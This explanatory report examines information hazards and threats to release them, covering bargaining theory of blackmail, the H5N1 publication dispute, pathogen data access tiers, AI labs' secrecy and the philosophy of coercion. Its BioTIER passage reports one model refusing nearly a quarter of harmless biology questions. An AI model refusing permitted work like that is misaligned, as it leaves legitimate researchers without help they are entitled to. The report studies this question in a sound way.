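# Infohazard threats and the refusal to concede to them

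## What an infohazard is and how a threat works

An infohazard, or information hazard, is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Anyone who holds such information can try to profit by threatening to release it unless a target meets a demand. For example, a criminal group might copy a hospital's patient records and demand money not to post them. The target can concede, negotiate or refuse. Some targets adopt a no-concessions policy, which is a standing decision to give threateners nothing, even when conceding would be better in a particular case. They hope that people who expect to gain nothing will not make threats.

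Since the Cold War, bargaining theorists have studied whether that hope is sound, and more recently decision theorists, criminologists and people who run experiments on AI agents have too. Much of the argument is about what the threatener would do after a refusal, and which side was first to bind itself to a course of action. It also matters who would be hurt, because publishing letters embarrasses the person who wrote them, while publishing a recipe for a pathogen endangers people who had no part in the dispute.

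### Hazardous information

The term comes from Bostrom's philosophy paper *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help some agent to cause it. The definition covers only true information, so it excludes a threat to circulate a forged photograph. It includes risks that never lead to harm. Convergence Analysis, a research group that published a guide to the concept, gives the example of a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology, which counts as an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. The group still requires a specific reason to suspect harm, and would not apply the label to all of biology.

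Only a few of the many hazards Bostrom catalogues matter for threats. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without detailed data. The idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb may be all the guidance a capable developer needs, and merely demonstrating that a bomb is possible makes others more likely to succeed in building one. Ideas are harder to use in a threat than data, because proving to the target that one has the idea usually means revealing it. With data, the threatener can prove possession by showing a sample and withholding the rest.

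An attention hazard arises when someone points to information that is already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has to search through an enormous number of possible ways to do harm, and anyone who singles out the potent ones shortens that search. A threatener therefore doesn't necessarily need a secret, and can do damage by directing a crowd to unread material in an archive. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

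Data, idea and attention hazards differ in how the information travels. Bostrom defines an enemy hazard by its effect: an enemy, or potential enemy, becomes stronger by learning something. A burglar who knows where a family keeps its money and when it will be home is better at burglary. The same item can fall under both headings, so a weapon blueprint is a data hazard and, in a hostile army's hands, an enemy hazard too. (The catalogue also includes a "commitment hazard", in which learning something weakens the learner's own position, as when a blackmail victim first hears of the threat.)

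An information hazard is a hazard to somebody in particular. Bostrom gives the example of police learning where a criminal is hiding, which may be good overall but is an information hazard from the criminal's point of view.

### The dispute over the word

Yudkowsky (2022), a writer on AI safety, objected to that breadth in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, and argued for keeping the word for a stranger and rarer case, information that the hearer personally would rather not hear. He asks the reader to imagine a cheap way of making nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing it would not hurt the average person and might even be worth money to them, but society would much prefer that nobody knew. Yudkowsky would also rather the DNA sequence of smallpox were unknown, but does not expect to suffer from reading it. By contrast, someone halfway through a novel might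 pay a penny not to hear a spoiler, and people who hide spoilers behind a warning do so for the reader's sake.

"Infohazard" had come to sound mystical because of the cases where knowledge itself harms the person who has it, and he did not want that connotation attached to the mundane practice of keeping dangerous things secret. For information that harms others, he first preferred "sociohazard". He then took a liking to a commenter's pun, "outfohazard", but his mind kept correcting it to "exfohazard", and he settled on that.

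The new word caught on in a small circle. GreaterWrong's *Information Hazards*, an index of posts from LessWrong, the forum where the proposal appeared, lists titles containing "exfohazard" or a variant from late 2022 to 2025. But the index still defines an infohazard broadly, as true information that could harm people or other sentient beings if known. One later reviewer of Yudkowsky's post replied that people in biodefence do use Bostrom's broad meaning and that the narrow one is rare in practice. The reviewer thought the narrow meaning should get the new name, "cognitohazard", but admitted that this word never caught on either. Convergence Analysis calls the narrow usage a misuse.

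From here on, this report uses "infohazard" in Bostrom's broad sense. The narrow sense would exclude nearly every threat worth discussing, because stolen letters and patient records don't harm the strangers who read them. Yudkowsky's complaint is still a useful warning, because "hazard" suggests something everyone should want contained, and a person with an embarrassing past can apply the word to facts that everyone else would be better off knowing.

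### The parts of a threat

A threat to release information has the same structure as a threat to break a window. The threatener makes a demand and says what they will do if the target refuses. Carrying out the threat usually has some downside for the threatener. The target has some expectation, right or wrong, about whether the threatener would follow through.

Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how to make extortion less feasible, shows the order of these parts with a toy case. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice owns a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. She first chooses whether to threaten and how much to ask for. Bob then chooses whether to give in, and finally Alice chooses whether to press the button. Pressing it would hurt Bob twenty times as much as Alice, and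 Baumann counts a lopsided ratio like this among the conditions for extortion to work well. But the ratio does not settle what Bob should do, because pressing the button would cost Alice $500 and by then could gain her nothing.

The economist Thomas Schelling had identified this decades earlier in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which distinguishes two kinds of threat. A firm that promises to cut its price if a competitor does is only reporting its own incentives, since it would cut the price anyway. In the more interesting kind, someone threatens an act that he has no incentive to perform, either before the event or after it. He wants the threat to succeed, in which case he never has to carry it out.

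So the threatener must give the target reason to expect the act. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the text of a lecture that the strategist Daniel Ellsberg gave in 1959, describes threats as inherently somewhat implausible, because carrying them out would hurt the threatener or even be irrational. Ellsberg listed four ways to overcome this. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational, which is easiest for people who really are irrational.

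People can commit themselves to a position by binding themselves or putting up a forfeit, as in Schelling's example of buying a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he loses $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 for the house would then cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. He doesn't need to bluff, because he can show the seller the bet. Schelling concluded that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself.

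### The file

An example with round numbers shows how much the outcome depends on who is bound to a course of action. Someone has copied a private file and demands 30 from its owner, the target, for not publishing it. The target would lose 100 if the file were published, in units that combine money, distress and trouble. The threatener loses 5 by making the threat, through the work and the risk of arrest, and would lose another 10 by publishing. If the target pays, he keeps quiet, since he would gain nothing from publishing to offset that loss. The situation can end in four ways.

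| Ending | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target pays | −30 | +25 |
| Threat, the target refuses, no publication | 0 | −5 |
| Threat, the target refuses, publication | −100 | −15 |

The standard way to solve such a game is backward induction, in which one works out what the last player to move would choose, then what the player before would do knowing that, and so on back to the first move. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, the player with the last move would take a payoff of 5 over a payoff of 4. Her opponent would get −1 if she took the 5, so he chooses a different branch earlier in the game, and she ends up with 0. If she could have bound herself to take the 4, he would have let her have it, at no loss to himself.

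**Neither side can commit.** In the file game, the threatener moves last if the target refuses. Publishing would leave him at −15 and doing nothing would leave him at −5, so he would do nothing, and the threat is empty. The target foresees this and refuses, because refusing loses nothing and conceding means paying 30. The threatener foresees the refusal and never writes the letter, because writing it would leave him at −5 instead of 0.

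Suppose the threatener plans to publish if refused and the target plans to pay. Neither could do better by changing plans alone, so the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium. This doesn't make the threat credible, because once the target pays, the threatener never has to decide whether to publish. Backward induction keeps only plans that each player would still follow at every point the game might reach (a subgame perfect equilibrium), which rules this pair out.

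In *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, Shavell and Spier (2002) reached the same result in a more general model: a threatener cannot extract money if carrying out the threat is costly and he cannot commit. The result depends on the cost. If a newspaper would buy the file for more than it costs to publish, the threatener would want to publish even after being paid, and in their model with a fixed last round, the victim pays nothing and the threatener publishes. Repeated payments can restrain him only when the game has no fixed end, because he then stays quiet to get the next one.

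The result also depends on the target knowing the threatener's costs, and therefore that the threat is empty. A target who doesn't know this and puts the chance of publication above 30 per cent expects to lose more than 30 by refusing, and so pays. A bluffer gains 25 from each target who pays and loses 5 on each who doesn't, so bluffing is profitable if more than one target in six pays.

People may also carry out a threat because they are angry. In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) tested threats in a laboratory game with real money. In one version, the first player could share, keeping $7 and leaving $13 to the second, or could grab. After a grab, the second player could accept $3 while the first took $17, or could punish, which left both with nothing. Since $3 is better than nothing, backward induction implies that a threat to punish is not credible. Yet when second players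 could send messages, threats led to more costly punishment and deterred grabbing.

Dufwenberg and his co-authors explain this by frustration, which they measure as the gap between what a player expected and the best he can still get. The larger the gap, the more he will give up to hurt the other player. In the file game, a threatener who counted on payment expected 25 and can now do no better than −5, so his frustration is 30. Since publication would do 100 of damage, he need only be very slightly vengeful to publish, even though doing so lowers his own payoff by 10. A threatener who expected a refusal would feel no such frustration or anger. However, the laboratory threats were meant to protect a share that the second player stood to lose, and a professional extortionist may well react more calmly when a stranger refuses him.

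**Only the threatener is committed.** Suppose the threatener now posts a forfeit of 12, which he loses if the target refuses and he fails to publish. After a refusal, backing down would leave him at −17 and publishing at −15, so he would publish. Any forfeit above 10 has the same effect. The target now compares losing 30 with losing 100, and pays. The threatener comes out 25 ahead and keeps his forfeit. He could also demand a different sum. Anything above 5 repays him for making the threat, and the target does better to pay anything below 100 than to refuse, so a threatener who knows these numbers could ask for 95.

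Schelling used a phrase from accident law to describe this position: the committed threatener has left the other party the "last clear chance" to avoid the damage. This is also why the file can stay private even when the threatener is fully committed to publishing it after a refusal, because the target is less likely to refuse when publication is more certain to follow.

**Only the target is committed.** Suppose instead that the target has committed to refusing, and the threatener knows this before he acts. He can't get paid, so a threat would cost him 5 and gain him nothing. He makes no threat, and the target keeps her 30 and her privacy. She loses nothing by having this policy, because no one tests it.

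An uncommitted threatener who knows his target is well informed makes no threat either, but that target's safety depends on her judging him correctly. A target committed to refusing doesn't have to judge whether he is bluffing or angry, but she does need him to know about her commitment. A threatener who is unsure whether she would pay weighs a gain of 25 against what he would lose if she refused. If he means to bind himself to publish, he would lose 15, so the threat is worthwhile only if he puts the chance of payment above 37.5 per cent. Her commitment doesn't lower that estimate if he has never heard of it.

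Timing matters for the same reason. According to Schelling, protection against extortion depends on refusing to negotiate, or on being unavailable or unable to do so, and the target should show its obstinacy before the other side commits itself. Being out of town doesn't help once the messenger is on the way with a threat that the sender can't call back.

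## How biosecurity and AI researchers handle hazardous information

A threat to release information gives leverage only while the threatener has the information and most other people don't. Whether anyone is in that position depends largely on how much dangerous knowledge researchers publish, withhold or share with a select few. A public dispute among biologists over this in 2011 and 2012 showed that withholding a result is harder than it seems.

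### The H5N1 papers

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team in the Netherlands had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers most often use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached similar results. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people who had caught it, but it did not spread between people. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that Fouchier called his strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

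The US government had funded both projects, and the teams had already submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. There was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results at that stage because of possible misuse, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. The journals' editors turned to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that could be misused. The board had no legal power to stop publication or require changes, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes.

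In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that neither paper should appear in full. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, its main reason was that the benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of wild birds did not justify the security risk. The journals could print the findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, certain authorised researchers would still get the full details.

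That plan was abandoned in the spring. In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva led 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries to write a letter calling for full publication. The US government then asked the board to review revised manuscripts, and the board reversed itself. Its consensus was that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. But one member, Ken Berns, gave a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*: no good international mechanism existed for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. *Nature* published its paper on 2 May.

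Even a working system of redaction would have protected only the methods, which in Bostrom's terms were a data hazard. The news that H5N1 could be made to spread between mammals was an idea hazard, and Fouchier had disclosed it in Malta before the board reviewed either paper.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) uses H5N1 as one of three cases to argue that biology's security practices cope badly with hazardous information. It recommends anticipating the hazard before the work starts, weighing how much the results would help good and bad actors, and disclosing them in the way that most disadvantages the bad actors. The first recommendation addresses a problem in the H5N1 case, where the board began its review with finished manuscripts. The last involves choosing whom to tell and when. For example, someone who finds a flaw in the software that DNA manufacturers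 use to screen orders could tell the manufacturers first.

*Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (2024) similarly advises researchers in that position to take as few steps as possible towards an actual biological hazard, because a working demonstration may spread more dangerous knowledge than a theoretical description, and making the demonstration could be a crime.

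### Restricting pathogen data

The NSABB had no system for sharing sensitive details with the right people. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose building one in advance, mainly with AI models in mind. Some models now learn from genetic sequences much as chatbots learn from text. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model did poorly on tasks about human viruses. Further training on human viruses improved its performance. Bloomfield and colleagues infer that the data matter a great deal. They think data are a good place to apply controls because pathogen data are costly to produce, while computing power and code are easy to get.

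They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what a model could learn.

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern; this level holds the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed, with access logs and download limits |
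| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as the ability to cross into humans | Accredited users with hardware keys; watermarked data |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval for each use, in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural forms | Advance screening of users, with the heaviest monitoring |

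The secure environment at the top two levels is a "trusted research environment". Researchers send their code to the data and take away only results that have passed a check, so the data never leave. OpenSAFELY, in England, already handles health records this way. Where users can take copies, the proposal relies more on tracing. Officials could use a hidden watermark to trace a leaked file to its source, decoy records could trigger an alarm when opened, and software could look for suspicious behaviour, such as a large download a week before a user leaves a job. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that watermarks do not yet reliably survive editing, and want marks that are hard to use to frame an innocent person.

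Under the legal half of the scheme, the US Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board. Its rules would cover only newly created data but would apply to every scientist, including those in private laboratories, who often fall outside rules attached to government grants. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it. A committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the researcher could appeal to an independent body. The deadline and right of appeal are a response to problems at the National Institutes of Health, where committees can take months to rule on requests for genetic data and scientists who are refused have little chance of appeal.

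Bloomfield and colleagues want the restrictions to be narrow because open data speed up discovery and let others check results, and because they think governments should be wary of limiting expression. They would also lift the limits on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, when rapid sharing does most good. Narrow rules have to be clear, and the proposed ones are not yet. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US policy for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but they use the same phrase to define their own levels. They leave it to the board to replace the phrase with lists of virus families, data types and quantities. They also base the levels on the assumption that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are especially useful to a model. They accept that they will have to redraw the levels if models can learn enough from sequences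 alone.

### Biologists and chatbots

Much hazardous knowledge is already in the scientific literature, and a chatbot trained on that literature can find and explain it. Developers have responded by giving different users different answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vet users who want advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic's leading model, Fable, passed most biology and chemistry requests to an older model that the company considered safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that vetting could build on drug companies' existing protocols for handling dangerous material.

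Vetting requires some agreement about who should see what. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) proposes three categories. "Catastrophe Avoidance" is a tiny set of the most dangerous topics, which developers should remove from training data and models should refuse to discuss with general users. Only specially vetted biosecurity testers would have access, so that they could check what a model can still do after the safeguards are in place. "Biomedical DURC" (dual-use research of concern) covers methods that legitimate scientists need but others could misuse. Verified researchers could ask about these. "Related Biology" covers harmless questions, some deliberately close to dangerous topics, which a model should never refuse.

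Fifteen specialists wrote 542 questions across the categories, and the team asked 52 models each question ten times. Of the 398 questions that a model should refuse an ordinary user, the strictest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused 96.4 per cent and the most permissive refused 5.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also refused nearly a quarter of the harmless questions, while most models answered more than 98 per cent of them. The trade-off isn't fixed, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised its refusal rate on the risky questions from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent between May and July 2026 and still answered almost as many harmless ones.

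The most permissive model alone answered 379 of the 398 risky questions. The test recorded whether a model gave a substantive answer but did not check whether the answer was correct, so this is an upper limit on what an ill-intentioned user would gain. Still, one company's caution gives little protection if the user can go to another company.

### Information that speeds up AI

Some AI researchers also apply the word "infohazard" to ideas unrelated to weapons. Conjecture, an AI safety company that published its internal policy in 2022, uses it for information that would hasten artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. The company believed AGI was not many years away and that others were racing towards it without restraint. If so, a technique for training networks faster leaves less time to work out how to make them safe. As with Yudkowsky's household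 nuclear weapon, the person who learns the technique may well profit from it, but the danger falls on everyone.

Safety research can produce hazardous information even when it isn't aimed at improving capabilities, because studying how a model works may reveal how to improve it. Conjecture therefore assigns every project one of three disclosure levels.

A *secret* project has a written list of the people who know about it. The list must include the "infohazard coordinator", who has access to every secret and was at that time the company's head. Everything related to the project is also secret, unless the members have agreed in writing on exceptions. Any member can propose telling someone new, but the others may object and the coordinator has a final veto. The company shares secrets by word of mouth where it can, because documents leave traces.

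*Private* information is restricted to a group, such as Conjecture plus another laboratory, and nobody may post it on a public forum. The group's boundaries are vague because no one can track every conversation, and the company advises using this level sparingly. *Public* information is open to anyone, and the company assumes that it can never take it back. Making a private project public requires the agreement of all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders.

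At Conjecture, anyone can ask to start a project as a secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. The company fires employees who leak on purpose, including senior ones, but treats honest mistakes more leniently. Even revealing its interest in a published method for faster training counts as a likely infohazard, because that would draw attention to the method, which is an example of Bostrom's attention hazard.

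Short lists reduce the chance of a leak. If each of 30 employees has a 95 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, and they behave independently, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.95³⁰, or 21 per cent. With only five people on the list, it is 77 per cent. For 30 employees, the chance rises to 74 per cent if the individual figure is 99 per cent, and falls to 4 per cent if it is 90 per cent.

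In November 2026 Anthropic, a much larger company, used the same argument against publishing evidence about itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

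Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would also have shown others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought the company had made the right call.

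Either of his two reasons, competition or safety, would be enough for a company to delete passages about what was making it faster. An outsider who can't see those passages therefore can't tell how much each reason contributed.

### The case against secrecy

Critics inside biosecurity complain that nobody agrees on what is too dangerous to share. Even senior specialists set different thresholds, and they struggle to explain why without describing the information they want to withhold. AI has the same problem: *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) finds no clear and consistently applied boundary around the model capabilities that create the greatest risk. Conjecture treats doubtful ideas as secret and refers them to the coordinator. This settles who decides, but it also means the company will hide some harmless ideas. Conjecture itself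 says that most ideas are food for other people's thinking and have value only when shared.

Newcomers have no good way to learn which information is too hazardous to share. In the effective altruism movement, which funds a good deal of work on catastrophic pandemics, critics say that junior people defer to senior ones without hearing their reasons, and settle on a few approved projects such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light. Policymakers would also have to take a lot on trust if someone proposed buying powered respirators for 1 per cent of the world's population but wouldn't describe the kind of pandemic that would justify it. At $500 each, the respirators would cost $40 billion and last about five years.

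Those critics don't want everything published. They suggest a cautious written guide, a trusted person whom newcomers can ask, and a private forum for vetted members. Funders also keep quiet because writing takes time or because they worry about donors and publicity. In those cases, they could be more open without helping anyone build a weapon.

Secrecy can also delay defences. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, said in the Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. Delays in sharing it therefore also slow the people working on protection. Secure research environments and the exemption for outbreaks are meant to reduce these delays, but they can't remove them for a researcher who needs the data before anyone has noticed an outbreak.

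Restriction does not reliably keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers, which makes the delay harder to accept. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading AI tools for biology, in which 61.5 per cent of the tools rated potentially dangerous were fully open-source. They also conclude that filtering training data is not enough on its own, because others can add the missing data back. Defenders of restriction mostly agree. Steph Guerra of RAND (2026), a policy research institute, said that no single measure is bulletproof, and proposed nine that would each make an attack somewhat harder. It seems right to judge restriction by whether it makes attacks harder, though that standard offers little reassurance about information that is already public.

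The main objection to secrecy in AI is that it prevents outsiders from checking what companies say. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, made this case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, six weeks before the Anthropic assessment appeared. She argues that AI companies learn about one another's safety practices mostly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Publication, she says, also brings in scientists who gain much less than company staff from moving fast, and it lets readers judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable and that METR has itself withheld material, such as the prompts it used in an investigation.

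Cotra's first argument and McCandlish's defence both rely on the fact that competitors copy what they read. Cotra wants them to copy safety methods, while McCandlish doesn't want them to copy whatever is speeding up research. These goals are compatible when the two kinds of information can be separated, but they mostly can't be in an assessment of how fast a company is moving and why.

One reply is to let someone trustworthy see everything and report the conclusions. METR did this, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that the public then had to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. Anthropic had by then agreed to a stronger arrangement for future work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reported in October that the terms give six METR employees access to internal systems, bar Anthropic from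 vetoing their findings, and let METR publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, and model architecture stays off limits. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but suggested that Congress should demand the full version of about 100 pages.

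### What secrecy leaves for a threatener

All of these practices reduce the number of people who could make an infohazard threat. A threat to publish information is empty if anyone can get it from a permissive chatbot, or if the person making the threat has never seen it. But restriction also raises the value of whatever stays secret. Publishing a dataset that thousands of laboratories already hold changes little, while publishing one that only twenty people hold could undo the whole effort to contain it, which gives those who made the effort a reason to concede.

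Classification also helps a threatener. A thief who has a file marked BDL-4 doesn't have to convince the target that it is dangerous, because experts have already judged that it is. Similarly, a thief can learn from the stated reason for Anthropic's redactions that the missing passages would be valuable to Anthropic's competitors.

In the file game, if the threatener published, the target lost 100 and the threatener lost 10. Successful secrecy raises the target's loss. Watermarks and access logs raise the threatener's loss by making it more likely that the authorities will catch whoever publishes, which gives a threatener who has not committed himself to publishing more reason to back down. Watermarks and logs work best against insiders, whose names are on the access list. An outsider who steals a researcher's login leaves a trail that leads to the researcher. Conjecture designed its policy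 to prevent accidental leaks and left spies to other measures.

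## Why a threat to disclose counts as coercion

Publishing a stolen file of pathogen data is wrong whether or not the thief asked for money first. But many blackmailers threaten only what they are free to do anyway. In *Competing Theories of Blackmail*, Robinson, Cahill and Bartels (2010) give the example of an acquaintance who is having an affair. Anyone who knows about the affair may legally tell his wife or ask him for $100. Threatening to tell her unless he pays $100 is a crime, even if he thinks it a bargain and pays at once.

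Legal scholars call this the paradox of blackmail. It matters to anyone with a no-concessions policy, because they have to distinguish coercive threats from other conditional demands, such as a customer's threat to shop elsewhere.

Two legal acts can together make a crime without any paradox. Dominiak and Wysocki (2026), in *Libertarianism and the Paradox of Blackmail*, note that a person may be drunk, and may be in charge of a car, but not both at once. Drunk driving creates a danger that neither act creates alone. It is harder to say what blackmail adds, since the husband would be worse off if the blackmailer had told his wife. Levy (2007), in *The Solution to the Real Blackmail Paradox*, therefore describes the paradox as a conflict between a strong intuition that blackmail should be a crime and equally strong arguments that it shouldn't.

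### What makes a proposal a threat

Most modern work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* lists the conditions that Nozick thought were all necessary for coercion. In the file game, they require that the threatener wants to stop the target from keeping her money and tells her that he will publish if she keeps it. Publication must make keeping the money worse for her than paying. She must believe him and pay, partly to make publication less likely.

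On this account, if the target refuses, the threatener has attempted coercion but has not coerced her. Some philosophers object that the threatener does the same thing whether or not she gives in, and that her answer may depend on her mood that day. They would call the threat coercive even when it fails. That usage seems better for anyone drawing up a policy, because they have to classify a demand before deciding how to answer it.

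These conditions don't yet separate threats from offers. "Your money or your life" is robbery when a man in an alley says it, but a drug company could make the same proposal about a life-saving medicine. The difference lies in the baseline, the situation with which the proposal's outcomes are compared. A proposal is a threat if the outcome the target likes less is worse for them than the baseline. A passer-by who refuses the robber gets hurt, which wouldn't normally happen, so the robber has made a threat. A customer who doesn't pay a travel agent gets no holiday, which is how things stood before, so the agent has made an offer.

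Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". That can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, which Kiener, in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, calls the statistical and moral baselines. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes one day to spare him if he does a certain task. The owner is offering a favour by the statistical baseline, but threatening a beating by the moral one, because he ought not to beat the slave at all. Nozick's rule was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer the moral one, so the proposal counts as a threat.

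Stolen data can also make it unclear whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. Suppose a gang posts every file it steals on a public site, then tells a hospital that it will leave out the hospital's records for a fee. This is an offer compared with what the gang usually does but a threat compared with what it ought to do, and any hospital would prefer the second baseline.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events is an unstable standard. His example, cited in the ethics course handout *Coercion* (2026), is a merchant who raises his prices. The merchant's customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Relying entirely on what the recipient wants would not help either. Workers would like wages for doing nothing, so by that standard an employer who threatened to fire idle workers would be coercing them.

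Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion became the standard work, relied on the moral baseline. He held that someone makes a threat by proposing to leave the target worse off than she ought to be, and that the threat is coercive if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. This account resolves the cases of the merchant and the employer but brings back the paradox. If the husband has no right to his wife's ignorance, telling her leaves him no worse off than he ought to be, and the blackmailer seems to have made him an offer rather than a threat.

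### What is wrong with selling silence

One answer is that the blackmailer would be wrong to tell the wife. The legal theorist Mitchell Berman infers the blackmailer's motive from his demand. Someone who thought she ought to know would tell her, but the blackmailer is willing to keep quiet for money. If he tells her after the husband refuses to pay, he will be doing it to retaliate. That would be wrong, even though telling her out of concern might not be. The blackmailer has therefore threatened to do something wrong, as an ordinary extortionist does.

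Rivlin (2015), in *Blackmail, Subjectivity and Culpability*, defends a similar view and tests it on a harder case. A journalist about to publish a secret realises that it will hurt the man it concerns, and offers to drop the story if the man pays him for his lost time. The journalist doesn't seem to want to hurt anyone. Rivlin replies that the journalist could drop the story for nothing, and that he says he will otherwise publish because this gives the man a reason to pay. The prospect of harm therefore serves the journalist's purpose. This reply is less convincing if the journalist would have published anyway, because he is then describing a plan he already had.

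Many moral philosophers deny that a person's intentions affect whether an act is permissible. Rivlin argues that harmful intentions can still matter to what the law should punish. Westen (2012), in *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, disagrees about the hardest cases, such as a threat to reveal a celebrity's adultery. He argues that these threats are crimes because of an intuition that people are culpable for harm they set out to cause, even when they reasonably believe it is the lesser evil. He thinks lawmakers are wrong to apply that intuition to these cases.

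James Lindgren, another legal scholar, focuses instead on whose interest the blackmailer is bargaining with. A wife has an interest in knowing about her husband's affair, and the blackmailer uses that interest for his own benefit. Someone who demands money for not reporting a crime is similarly bargaining with the state's power to prosecute. In Lindgren's words, he uses leverage "that is less his than someone else's". By contrast, a driver may threaten to sue the person who damaged his car, because the claim is his own.

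Levy argues that the threat itself makes blackmail wrong. He compares it to menacing, harassment and stalking, which are crimes because they are likely to cause the victim great fear and anxiety, usually on purpose. Disclosure can cause as much distress, but it is legal because society values free speech more than freedom from emotional injury. That justification does not extend to selling silence. But a threat to sue can be just as frightening, so Levy also has to explain which frightening threats have a good enough justification.

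Libertarians such as Murray Rothbard and Walter Block would legalise blackmail because it threatens nobody's person or property. Dominiak and Wysocki reply that blackmail is sometimes fraud. Someone who borrows money without intending to repay it gets it by deception, and so does a blackmailer who threatens to publish but doesn't mean to. They think this covers many cases, because publishing is often of little use to the blackmailer, and they extend the argument to blackmailers who haven't decided whether they would publish.

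Proponents of the fraud explanation accept that it doesn't cover every threatener. In the file game, a threatener who bluffs commits fraud, but one who posts a forfeit and intends to publish does not. A threatener could avoid committing fraud by making his threat more dangerous, so fraud can only be part of what is wrong with blackmail.

### The case for legal blackmail

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the law should allow blackmail. In *Should Blackmail be Legal?*, a debate between Mowshowitz and Hanson, he began with gossip, which helps enforce social norms because people who break them fear for their reputations. He argued that blackmail adds to that fear because people have more reason to use a secret if they can earn money from it. Even if a husband pays to keep his affair secret and his wife never learns of it, the cost discourages affairs.

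Hanson also finds the law inconsistent, because a rich man may offer someone money to sign a non-disclosure agreement, but the other person may not demand money for silence. People can easily get round the rule by having a lawyer drop hints. He denies that blackmail always harms its target. If the blackmailer would otherwise have told everyone, the chance to buy his silence is a benefit. And he argues that a ban mainly protects powerful people, who have the most to lose from exposure.

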